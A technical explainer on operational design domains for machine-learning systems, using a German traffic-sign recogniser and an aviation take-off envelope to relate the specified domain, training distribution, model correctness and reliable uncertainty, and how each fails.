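# Zones of the operational design domain for machine-learning systems: expected behaviour and failure modes in each

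## What an operational design domain is, and what machine learning changes

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer may offer a function only for motorways in dry daylight. The usual definition is in J3016, the engineering society SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (driving wherever a human could). SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021.

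*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes SAE International's 2021 definition of an operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The definition gives as examples restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, quotes the same wording from the 2018 edition. The wording may no longer be the latest, since a reseller lists a September 2026 revision as current.

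The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted this definition for aviation. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine-learning applications attaches the ODD to an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded group of hardware and software items that supports one function and includes at least one learned model. The larger system around the constituent has its own, coarser "operational domain". The constituent's ODD specifies operating parameters, the "range and distribution" within which the constituent should operate, and any dependencies between the parameters, such as a lower permitted speed in poor visibility. A list of permitted conditions would satisfy the SAE definition, but by including "distribution", EASA also asks for how often each condition occurs. The concept paper is preliminary guidance; EASA later proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in a Notice of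 Proposed Amendment.

The example is a traffic-sign recogniser for German roads. A camera behind the windscreen supplies images, a neural network gives each sign one label from a fixed list of German signs, and the car uses the label to set its speed or to stop. The ODD might cover driving on public roads in Germany in daylight, at up to 130 km/h and in no more than moderate rain.

### Why a safety claim depends on the ODD

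Evidence about safety always comes from a particular set of conditions. Suppose the supplier tests the recogniser on 100,000 signs in German daylight and counts 50 wrong labels. This result supports a claim about performance in German daylight but not about performance at night, and testing another 100,000 daylight signs would not change that.

Developers present such evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a described use in a described environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that the descriptions of the system and environment together define the ODD, and that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that a safety guarantee must include a requirement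 that the system operate within its domain.

*Operational Design Domain*, an introduction from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, counts any operation outside the ODD as unsafe, even if nothing goes wrong. Its example is an automatic parking function that may run without a driver ready to take over, but only on one geo-fenced campus. The vehicle must continuously compare actual conditions with the ODD. When conditions leave the ODD (an ODD exit), a fallback prepared in advance takes over. For example, the vehicle might drive to a roadside parking area and wait for instructions.

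The claim is therefore that the risk is acceptably low if conditions lie inside the ODD. It can fail to protect people in two ways. The car may leave the ODD without anyone noticing, in which case the claim no longer applies. Or the car may stay inside the ODD but meet conditions that the tests barely covered, in which case the claim applies but may be false. EASA tries to prevent the second case by asking applicants to demonstrate "completeness", meaning that they have verified the system across all the relevant conditions within the ODD. Stefani (2026) sees a basic engineering gap here, because an ODD is often just a list, which does not itself demonstrate coverage.

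### From words to pixels

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules that a reviewer can read. To make a neural network recognise a 30 km/h sign, developers collect labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to match its outputs to the labels as closely as it can, so no one writes the recognition rule. The network's output for a new photograph is extrapolated from those examples or, at best, interpolated between them.

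The National Academies describe the data as the specification for a machine-learning component. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between the responses to those examples. Some learning algorithms make this hard to guarantee.

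The ODD is defined in words and physical units, such as type of road, millimetres of rain and kilometres per hour, but the network receives only numbers. A small colour image of a sign, 48 pixels by 48, consists of 6,912 values between 0 and 255, and the number of possible images of that size has more than 16,000 digits. No one can specify exactly which of those images count as "moderate rain". Nor do the images reliably match the weather. On a dry afternoon, spray from a lorry can cover the windscreen and produce images that look like a downpour, while in heavy rain a nearby sign may be quite clear if the windscreen has just been wiped.

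Abrecht and colleagues therefore separate two distributions. The ODD distribution describes the world in the terms people use, such as weather, road features and traffic participants. The sensor data distribution describes the pixels or laser points that reach the network. It depends on both the ODD distribution and the sensor, so an ageing camera can change it even if the roads stay the same. They consider it practically impossible to list all the properties of the world that matter, and altogether impossible to write a detailed specification at the level of pixels. The written ODD can still guide data collection. If the supplier records signs under many real conditions, rather than only on a test track or in a simulator, the recordings will include details that nobody thought to specify.

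EASA narrows the same gap by allowing developers to add sensor-level parameters, such as brightness, contrast and the blur from camera vibration, to the constituent's ODD. It accepts that computer vision will still need some parameters in semantic terms. The added parameters do not translate "moderate rain" into a set of images, and it is doubtful that anyone could write such a translation.

### The training distribution, and how conditions drift from it

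The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. If the supplier's cars photographed signs around Munich from April to September, the training distribution reflects what that collection method tends to produce, such as many speed limit signs, much sunshine and few snow-covered signs. The training set is a sample from this distribution. Developers commonly assume that test data and later operational data come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is a violation of this assumption.

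For an image x and its correct label y, the training distribution gives a joint probability p(x, y). This is the product of p(x), the probability that the image occurs, and p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. In the Munich recogniser's first winter, for example, low sun and frost on the signs change the images, but a 30 sign still means 30. Hodge and colleagues attribute such shifts to sensor faults, weather beyond what the designers anticipated, biased sampling, and use in places the system was not designed for, as when an owner imports a car built for American roads into Britain.

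In a semantic shift, the labels change in one of two ways. In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y), the appearance of each kind of sign, does not. For example, the German authorities might introduce a new sign for which the recogniser has no label. In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, as when a new regulation gives a different meaning to a sign already on the road. The network's output for that sign then becomes wrong, although nothing in the car or the image has changed.

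As written, the formula for a label shift also covers a milder case, in which familiar signs appear in new proportions. This can still matter because, as the National Academies note, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by allowing more mistakes on rare cases. Suppose the recogniser errs on 1% of common signs and 20% of rare ones. If rare signs make up 1% of what the car meets, the overall error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%. On a route where they make up 10%, the same network has an error rate of 2.9% on the same kinds of signs. The Academies report this problem in medicine, where a system trained on images from a university hospital is used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

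None of this requires an ODD exit. Winter daylight is inside the recogniser's ODD, and so are the rare signs.

### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier usually outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its label. The common method, softmax, computes exp(z) for each label, where z is the label's raw score, and divides it by the sum of exp(z) over all labels, so that the results add up to 1. If three labels have raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first gets a confidence of about 0.98.

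Calibration is the agreement between such confidences and actual success rates. A perfectly calibrated recogniser satisfies P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. For example, if it labels 1,000 signs with confidence 0.9, about 900 of those labels are right. If only 700 were right, the recogniser would be overconfident. Calibration is a property of averages over some population of inputs, and good calibration alone does not make a confidence useful. A recogniser that is right on 90% of signs and gives every label a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences do not help identify the wrong labels.

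According to Abrecht and colleagues, deep networks are typically poorly calibrated until developers explicitly correct them, and the calibration degrades on data from outside the training distribution. They add that softmax values are not probabilities of being right, because the calculation assumes a closed list of classes. If those classes are German road signs, the values for them sum to 1.0 even when the input is a Chinese road sign or a round advertisement with a red border. If the advertisement's raw scores are 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets 0.98, just as it would for a real German sign with the same scores.

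Uncertainty about a label can have different origins, which call for different remedies. Data-intrinsic (or "aleatoric") uncertainty comes from the input itself. When a distant speed-limit sign covers only eight by eight pixels, the image may fit 30 and 80 equally well. More training photographs would not resolve this, but a closer look might. The National Academies suggest that a car that cannot identify an object at 100 metres should slow down, move closer and let its vision system try again.

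Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the network has not learned. If the training set has only twelve photographs of a rare sign, many settings of the parameters fit those twelve about equally well but give different predictions for a thirteenth. Training on more photographs of the sign reduces this kind of uncertainty.

A single network can estimate data-intrinsic uncertainty if developers train it with a suitable loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Estimating model uncertainty requires an additional technique, such as running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. Either way, the estimate comes from a learned model, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that it generalises no more reliably than the network's other outputs. The estimate may therefore be wrong for unfamiliar inputs, which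 it is supposed to help detect.

### Faults, failures and hazards

In safety engineering, a fault is a defect or abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a cracked camera lens. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence that affects a component so that it can no longer function as intended, which includes both loss of function and malfunction. The recogniser could fail by giving no label or by labelling a 30 sign as 80, and each of these is a failure mode. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a car that drives at 80 past a school.

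With learned models, the first link of this chain is often missing. The network can give the wrong label even when the camera works, the software has no bug and the training ran as planned. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, addresses such cases, and Abrecht and colleagues use its terms. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which leads to an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour. In one of their examples, the triggering condition is an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. The network never trained on similar signs, so it does not recognise this one, and the vehicle may drive on. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also orders a stop, the vehicle stops and there is no hazardous behaviour. Both mistakes add equally to the error rate, which is a reason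 to judge a network by its failure modes as well as its accuracy.

A runtime monitor checks inputs, model internals or outputs during operation and can reject a prediction. In the sign recogniser, it might discard images that are too dark or too blurred and report "no reading" to the rest of the car. A monitor can also check whether the system is within its ODD. The National Academies describe one for a system restricted to freeways, daytime and good weather, which uses satellite positioning to identify the road and computer vision to measure the light and detect fog or rain. They also note that a monitor that relies on a learned component makes errors of its own, which can threaten safety.

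### ODD and OOD

The abbreviation ODD is easily confused with OOD, or OoD, which machine-learning researchers use for "out-of-distribution". EASA, which uses both ODD and OoD, defines out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution than that of the training set. Hodge and colleagues appear to write "ODD" where they mean "OOD" in at least two places, even in a review devoted to the subject.

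The concepts can be confused too. Hodge, Paterson and Habli use out-of-distribution detection to identify when a system leaves its ODD, and they use the same abbreviation for inputs outside the ODD and for inputs inside it that the model has not adequately covered. For the German recogniser, a rare German sign missing from the training photographs is inside the ODD but out-of-distribution. An Austrian speed limit sign just across the border is outside the ODD, but it may look so much like its German counterpart that nothing in the image distinguishes it from the training data.

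## The regions defined as sets, and how they overlap

The rare German sign and the Austrian speed limit sign show that the ODD and the training distribution have different boundaries. Two other regions also matter for safety, the inputs that the network gets right and the inputs for which its uncertainty estimate is reliable. Treating each region as a set of inputs lets a developer list the possible combinations and look for an example of each.

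Let X be the set of all inputs that could reach the sign recogniser. An input is a camera frame together with the circumstances in which the camera took it, such as the place, time and weather. The network receives only the pixels, but the input must include the circumstances because identical pixels could come from either side of the Austrian border, and only one side is in the ODD.

### Definitions of O, T, F and U

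O, the specified ODD, is the set of inputs whose circumstances satisfy the written ODD. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) notes that "designed" in the definition of an ODD means "specified", so O depends on what the designers wrote down, even if they intended something else. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to check whether an image belongs to O. Developers can use data recorded with the image, such as position, or properties of the image, such as brightness. The two checks can give different answers for the same image.

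T, the in-distribution region, is harder to pin down. The usual definition is that T contains the inputs drawn from the training distribution, but that describes where an image came from and does not mark out a region. A photograph taken in Salzburg was never drawn from the Munich distribution, even if a car in Munich could have recorded exactly the same pixels. To get a region, someone has to choose a cut-off:

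T = {x ∈ X : p(x) ≥ t}

Here p(x) is the density that the training distribution gives to the pixels of x, and t is a threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger T. T also depends on which differences count. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the meaning of "distribution" to be settled for each application, and reports that most research aims to detect new kinds of object and ignores changes in appearance. If only new kinds of object count, a frosted 30 sign in the Munich recogniser's first winter is inside T, because the training set is full of 30 signs, but it may be outside T if changes in appearance count too. Both readings are defensible, but a claim that the training data cover 95% of the ODD means little until the developer says which one applies.

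F, the model scope, comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They write f for the network and Ω for an oracle that always gives the correct answer:

F = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

F is specific to one network. If the supplier trains a second network on the same photographs and gets different weights, F will probably change, although O and T will not. For tasks without a fixed list of labels, F also depends on a tolerance. The network that Dario and colleagues tested draws a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. They count the box as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover, whereas most applications require only 50%. A stricter tolerance shrinks F even if the network stays the same. Nobody can map F completely, since that would require the correct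 answer for every possible input, and Dario and colleagues call the definition purely theoretical. A test set samples F at a finite number of points.

U, the reliable-uncertainty region, cannot be defined for one input at a time, because calibration is a property of averages. It has to be built from groups of similar inputs, such as small, distant signs in rain. One workable rule is that a group G belongs to U if

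P(wrong label | high confidence, x ∈ G) ≤ ε

where ε is an error rate that the developers have agreed to accept. A network that is never confident would pass this test everywhere, so developers also need to know how many correct labels it would lead the car to discard. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) treats such a region as an ODD of the uncertainty estimator's own, which can be wider than the ODD of the model.

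U and F overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose a distant sign looks equally like a 30 and an 80, and the network labels it 80 with a confidence of 0.5 when it is actually a 30. The label is wrong, so the input is outside F. It can still be inside U, because the car can disregard the label based on its low confidence. An input can also be inside F but outside U, if the network labels it correctly but its confident labels for that kind of sign are often wrong.

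### The cells, with an input for each

Four sets divide X into sixteen cells, since an input can be inside or outside each set. The table gives an example from each of the cells that matter most in the sign recogniser. Each row represents a group of similar inputs, and the entries for U assume a network that tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar images.

| Input | O | T | F | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
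| Clean 30 sign, Munich, June | in | in | in | in |
| Common sign that the network misreads with low confidence | in | in | out | in |
| Common sign that the network misreads with a confidence of 0.98 | in | in | out | out |
| Illuminated 80 on a motorway gantry, missing from the photographs but read correctly | in | out | in | out |
| Rare German sign, missing from the photographs and misread | in | out | out | out |
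| Austrian 30 sign just across the border | out | in | in | in |
| British 30 sign, read as 30 km/h | out | in | out | out |
| Sign lettered in Chinese characters | out | out | out | out |
| Random noise from a faulty camera, on a German road in daylight | disputed | out | out | out |

A network can miss a common sign even when there are many photographs of it. Hodge and colleagues describe developers who choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a network that has not learned one particular sign. Their rare sign, by contrast, appears in so few training images that the network may never learn it. A sign with twelve photographs out of 100,000 may be inside or outside T, depending on the threshold t.

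The network reads the gantry sign correctly, although the sign is in the coverage gap, the part of O outside T. Networks often generalise in this way, so they do not necessarily fail in the coverage gap, but their correct answers there have little evidence behind them.

The network labels the Austrian sign correctly and confidently, although the sign is outside the ODD. The British sign has the same red ring and nearly the same numerals as the German one, but its limit is 30 mph, so the correct label is about 48 km/h. The image is familiar, but the network labels it wrongly because the sign does not show the unit. In this case the error only makes the car drive too slowly.

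The sign in Chinese characters is outside F because the recogniser's closed list of labels does not include the right answer. More training on German photographs would not help, but adding a "none of these" label might.

Whether the noisy frame is inside the ODD depends on which conditions the ODD covers. If it covers only roads, weather and speed, a car driving in Germany in daylight is inside it however badly the camera is working. ISO 21448 also allows an ODD to include conditions of the driving system itself, such as its sensing capabilities, so an ODD that requires a working camera would exclude the frame.

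### The published partitions in common letters

In Hodge and colleagues' diagram, W is the full set of data that the system could meet, and it corresponds to X. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the region that the model covers. M has gaps, labelled B, where the model makes errors. The part of C outside M comes from insufficient or erroneous data, while the gaps B come from insufficient or erroneous learning. Both give the driver a wrong label, but the distinction helps a developer, who would collect more photographs for the first and change the training for the second.

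In the common notation, C is O and M is roughly T. If M without its gaps is T ∩ F, the inputs inside both T and F, then B is the part of T outside F. Hodge and colleagues call M in-distribution but describe the gaps inside it as out-of-distribution with respect to M, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words. An error on in-distribution data is a common sign that the network failed to learn. Hodge and colleagues' diagram also has no place for the gantry sign, because everything outside M counts as poorly covered, whether or not the network handles it correctly. For a car at automation level 5, C equals W, so no cells lie outside O and every failure occurs inside the ODD.

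Dario and colleagues start from the same kind of picture and give the model scope a boundary of its own, which overlaps that of the in-distribution domain. They then define three "data threats", meaning inputs with the potential to make the model fail:

- ODD violations are inputs outside O.
- Out-of-distribution threats are inputs inside O but outside T, and so make up the coverage gap.
- In-distribution errors are inputs inside T but outside F.

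These three categories and T ∩ F, where the model has seen similar data and gives the right answer, cover X without overlapping. An in-distribution error is an actual mistake, whereas an ODD violation or an out-of-distribution threat is only a warning that something may go wrong. The gantry sign, for example, would count as a threat although the network reads it correctly. Counting the inputs in all three categories would therefore not give the number of failures.

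*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines what a safety engineer should require of an out-of-distribution detector, a type of runtime monitor that accepts or rejects inputs. The paper's outermost region is the whole input space. This contains a region that people would consider reasonable, which in turn contains a "human-specified operational domain", corresponding to O. It places an image of random noise outside the reasonable region, because a fault-free camera could never take it.

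Call the set of inputs that the detector accepts A, and the set on which the network is certain K. The two containment requirements are

A ⊆ O and A ⊆ K

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The detector must reject everything outside the ODD and everything on which the network is uncertain. Neither requirement relates O to K, so engineers can check them separately. A proof is usually out of reach, but a sample of recorded data can provide statistical evidence, provided that the recordings include driving outside the ODD. Each accepted frame from outside the ODD is then a counterexample to the first requirement.

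Cheng and colleagues want K to be defined by an objective measure rather than a high softmax value, since the network's own confidence may be too high. They suggest checking whether the prediction for an input is correct, then making small random changes to the input and running the network on the results. This places K closest to F, with a margin around each point, and some distance from U.

They also require that the network's error rate stay below a threshold whenever it is certain. This requirement and the second containment do not guarantee an equally low error rate on accepted inputs. Suppose the network is certain about 10,000 signs and wrong about 50 of them, an error rate of 0.5%. If the detector accepts only 1,000 of these signs, including 40 that the network got wrong, the error rate on accepted signs is 4%. It is safer to measure the error rate directly on the inputs that the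 detector accepts, as Cheng and colleagues propose. The containments also set only an upper limit on A, so a detector that rejects every frame satisfies both but leaves the car without a sign recogniser.

| Common letter | Hodge and colleagues | Dario and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | world W | input space | input space |
| O | ODD, region C | ODD | human-specified operational domain |
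| T | model region M | in-distribution domain | nearest: inputs the detector accepts |
| F | nearest: M without the gaps B | model scope | nearest: inputs on which the network is certain |
| U | none | none | none |

### Whether T lies inside O

Hodge and colleagues draw M inside C without arguing for it. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that in theory the ODD and the in-distribution domain have no fixed relation, and that some in-distribution images may be outside the ODD. They choose to place T inside O because developers normally write the ODD first and then collect data to represent it, as safety authorities recommend. They also place F inside O because nobody should feed the model inputs from outside the ODD.

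These choices empty six of the sixteen cells by convention. If T and F both lie inside O, an input outside O must also be outside T and F. That leaves five of the eight combinations of O, T and F, and ten of the sixteen cells when U is included. The Austrian and British signs in the table no longer have a cell, although they still exist a few metres past the border.

Following the convention can require deleting much of the training data. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic runway images, of which only 7,868 (about 64%) were inside the ODD, and deleted the other 4,344 before training. Even after this, T is not quite inside O. Their ODD allows the aircraft to be up to 4 degrees to the side of the approach line, but an image taken at 4.1 degrees looks almost exactly like one taken at 4.0, so any plausible boundary around the training images would include both.

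The same study is inconsistent about O. The written ODD requires clear daylight and excludes fog and rain, but the dataset has no weather information, so the check covers only the aircraft's position and attitude. When Dario and colleagues add artificial fog to an image, it falls outside the written ODD but still passes the check. They leave corrupted images to the out-of-distribution monitor, whereas Cheng and colleagues would put at least the pure noise outside the operational domain. The dispute over the faulty camera is therefore partly about whether O constrains the world or the image, which is the gap between descriptions and pixels that Abrecht and colleagues identified.

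Cheng and colleagues treat containment as a requirement that a detector should be tested against. They concede that this requirement is unrealistic for some ODDs. If the operational domain is Munich, a standard learned detector is unlikely to tell whether an image comes from Munich or from another German city. They advise defining the operational domain by things that an analysis can find in the image, such as weather or features of pedestrians. This seems right for a detector that receives only images, but a car with satellite positioning can determine its location more easily.

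*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reverses the order and derives the ODD from the data, as a region that encloses the samples. The method excludes neural detectors, because a learned detector would need its own training, its own assurance and another ODD. Building O around the samples brings O and T close together, but it can also hide gaps in the data. A rare German sign that nobody photographed would fall outside the ODD instead of showing up as a gap in it, although the car would still meet the sign on the road.

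Keeping O and T as independent conditions avoids this. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the surrounding system must pass on only inputs that meet both. An input is "in-ODD" if it is consistent with the defined input space, and "in-distribution" if it is consistent with the intended function. A round advertisement with a red border, seen on a German street in daylight, could be in-ODD but not in-distribution. The evidence favours keeping the conditions independent. Containment is a reasonable aim for data collection, but a developer should check that it holds rather than assume it from a diagram.

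### Rival boundaries around the model

F has no settled name either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "in-model-scope" if the network's internal representation of it contains the meaningful features that the final stage has been shown to rely on. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output confidence is high.

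Suppose the sign recogniser correctly outputs "30", but does so using the row of houses behind the sign instead of the numerals. The input is in F because the output is correct. The feature-based definition rightly puts it out of scope, since the same network would probably output "30" for an 80 sign in front of similar houses. The right features can also be present when the label is wrong, so neither set contains the other. The feature-based set is more practical because a monitor can inspect internal features while the car is moving, whereas checking membership of F requires knowing the correct answer.

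*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) goes further and calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications. It redefines the term by the model's performance on an input, to show whether the prediction and its uncertainty estimate are reliable. This merges T, F and U into one boundary. One boundary may be enough for a system that only has to accept or reject a prediction, but a developer repairing the system needs to know more, because a missing photograph, a badly trained network and a misleading confidence require different fixes.

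### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 divides relevant scenarios into four areas, a division easily mistaken for one of the ODD. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the scheme, which classes each scenario as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and modify the function to reduce their risk. For the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, and a small area may still carry most of the risk.

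These areas contain scenarios, whereas O, T, F and U contain inputs. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. For example, a car approaches a school, a parked van hides the 30 sign, and the sign then comes into view. If the network misreads the sign in three early frames and reads it correctly in the next twenty, those three inputs are outside F, but the car may still slow down in time, so the scenario may not be hazardous.

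A scenario is "known" if the engineers are aware of it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this axis as the prior knowledge one may have of a scenario's occurrence. A rare sign that the engineers have listed as a problem but never photographed is part of a known scenario and is also in the coverage gap. The training set may also contain hundreds of frames with a low sun directly behind the sign, although nobody has considered how that affects the recogniser. Those frames are inside T, but the scenario is unknown until an engineer thinks of it, and it then becomes known without any change to the network or its data.

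Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, use the word differently. Their "known unknowns" are examples missing from the data but similar enough to existing ones that their labels follow automatically, as when software adds snow to a photograph of a labelled sign. All other missing examples are "unknown unknowns". This division does concern coverage and is close to the boundary of T. A reader who applies it to ISO 21448 will misread the standard.

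The set of hazardous cases is not the same as F either. Some wrong labels are harmless, and hazardous behaviour can occur when the network makes no mistake. ISO 21448 gives the example of a cruise control that drives too close to the vehicle in front because its specification of following distance is incomplete.

The areas also extend beyond the ODD. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the scenarios must cover the ODD and foreseeable misuse, and under ISO 21448 a driver who switches the function on outside its ODD is misusing it. Known hazardous scenarios can therefore lie inside or outside O. The same review found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how large the set of hazardous scenarios is.

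No standard appears to set out a four-zone scheme for a learned component. ISO 21448 defines the ODD but does not subdivide it by training coverage or model correctness. Dario and colleagues present their division as their own proposal, which they made because research on the ODD, out-of-distribution data and model scope had developed largely in isolation. The scheme of O, T, F and U draws on several sources. O comes from the driving and aviation standards, T from machine learning, F from Guérin and colleagues, and U from research on uncertainty estimation. A developer who uses this scheme in a safety case has to define and defend each boundary, because no standard has a clause to cite instead.

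## How the specified ODD is written, and how the specification fails

Designers write down only one of the four boundaries, the boundary of O. They can make a mistake in it before anyone has photographed a sign, and that mistake then affects the data collection, the tests and any monitor that checks for an ODD exit.

### Parameters, ranges and layers

A written ODD is mostly a list of parameters and the values each may take. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the product, such as air temperature, wind and ice. For optical sensors, they also include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe the product's own state, such as altitude, speed and pitch angle. System health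 parameters specify whether the system must work only when everything is intact or also with faults such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

In the sign recogniser's ODD, rain and daylight are environmental parameters and the 130 km/h limit is an operational one. The ODD has no health parameters, so it was unclear whether the noisy frame from the faulty camera was inside it. If the supplier adds a health parameter that requires the function to tolerate a failing camera, the frame is inside O and the function needs a safe response to it.

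A list of ranges describes a box with one dimension for each parameter. The true ODD is often only part of that box, because some combinations cannot occur or are too dangerous. For example, a designer who lists separate ranges for speed and rain accidentally permits top speed in the rain.

Large products also need more than one ODD. Kaakai and colleagues start from the operational domain of the whole product, which covers all foreseeable conditions under which it must fulfil its missions. Engineers divide this domain among the parts of the design, as they do with other requirements, and each part's portion is its ODD. In an aircraft, they work down from the system to a subsystem, then to the machine-learning constituent, and finally to the model. The constituent contains the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

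The model's ODD may be the same as the constituent's, but in practice it may be smaller. It can also be larger than the product's operational domain if the designers want a margin for robustness. Wherever a part has a smaller ODD than the part that contains it, the designers have to decide what handles the remaining conditions.

### Taxonomies and guidance in late 2026

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions for road vehicles and a format for writing an ODD. It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself under limited conditions. It does not cover basic test procedures for ODD attributes or requirements for monitoring them, so a supplier can describe "moderate rain" in standard terms and still have to work out how the car should recognise it. The 2023 edition was still current in August 2026. PAS 1883, an earlier taxonomy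 from the British standards body BSI, influenced ISO 34503 and has since become a guide to it. *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) explains the standard's grammar and adds examples.

Aviation has no finished equivalent. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) lists two later documents, the detailed specifications of November 2025 and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper from June 2026, but both are still proposals. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period on the specifications closed in March 2026, and the comments were still unanswered in September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

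The aviation industry is writing its own document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by the European standards organisation EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The title has also become more modest. It now refers to "considerations", whereas EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "process standard".

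Kaakai and colleagues expected their terms to become reference terms in this document. Until it is published, developers have to find a procedure elsewhere. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes processes for specifying the operational domain and the constituent's ODD in line with EASA's guidelines.

### A take-off envelope with three boundaries

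Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the division with only two parameters, altitude and Mach number, which is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. An aircraft's flight envelope contains the combinations of the two at which it must work properly. In the example, designers assign the take-off part of the envelope to a subsystem that uses machine learning, and its constituent receives this ODD:

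0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

Heavy aircraft such as freighters often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers excluded them on purpose, or they missed a requirement that will become apparent when freighters start using the system. In the second case, the ODD as operated extends to Mach 0.5. The designers also have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict it to altitudes of 0 ft and above.

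The model's ODD now lies inside the constituent's ODD as specified, which lies inside the ODD as operated. At Mach 0.3 and −500 ft, the constituent must respond without using the model, for example by looking up a value in a conventional table. At Mach 0.45 and 5,000 ft, a freighter needs a response that nobody specified.

The designers created the gap below sea level and can write a rule for it. They do not know about the gap above Mach 0.4, but a check in service would reveal it, because Mach number is a listed parameter and 0.45 is out of range.

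The ranges describe a rectangle, but Kaakai and colleagues draw the constituent's ODD as an irregular pentagon. They exclude the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft, even though each value is within its own range, because an aircraft at Mach 0 during take-off is standing on a runway and no runway is that high.

### Names for the data

Six categories describe where a data point lies relative to an ODD:

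- Nominal data lie in the interior of the ODD and are correct with respect to its requirements.
- Edge cases lie on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme permitted value.
- Corner cases have two or more parameters at their extremes. Feasible corner cases belong to the ODD and infeasible ones do not.
- Outliers lie outside the ODD. They include the infeasible corner cases.
- Inliers appear inside the ODD because of an error in data handling, such as a wrong unit.
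- Novelty data lie inside the ODD according to every listed parameter, but a correct description with at least one more parameter would have put them outside.

Kaakai and colleagues' formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" extreme value, which would make every edge case a corner case too. But they also say that the categories do not overlap, so the definition is better read as "two or more", the wording they later use for infeasible corners. The term "novelty" can also mislead, because machine-learning researchers often use "novelty detection" to mean spotting inputs that look unlike the training data, whereas novelty data, as the term is used here, can look entirely familiar.

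The next table applies the definitions to points in the take-off example.

| Point | Model's ODD | Constituent's ODD as specified | Constituent's ODD as operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | edge case | nominal | nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | feasible corner case | edge case | nominal |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | outlier | feasible corner case | edge case |
| Mach 0.45, 5,000 ft | outlier | outlier | nominal |
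| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | outlier | outlier | feasible corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | infeasible corner case | infeasible corner case | infeasible corner case |

The same take-off can be nominal for one layer and an outlier for another. A supplier who reports that the system "passed all edge cases" therefore has to say which layer's ODD the testers used.

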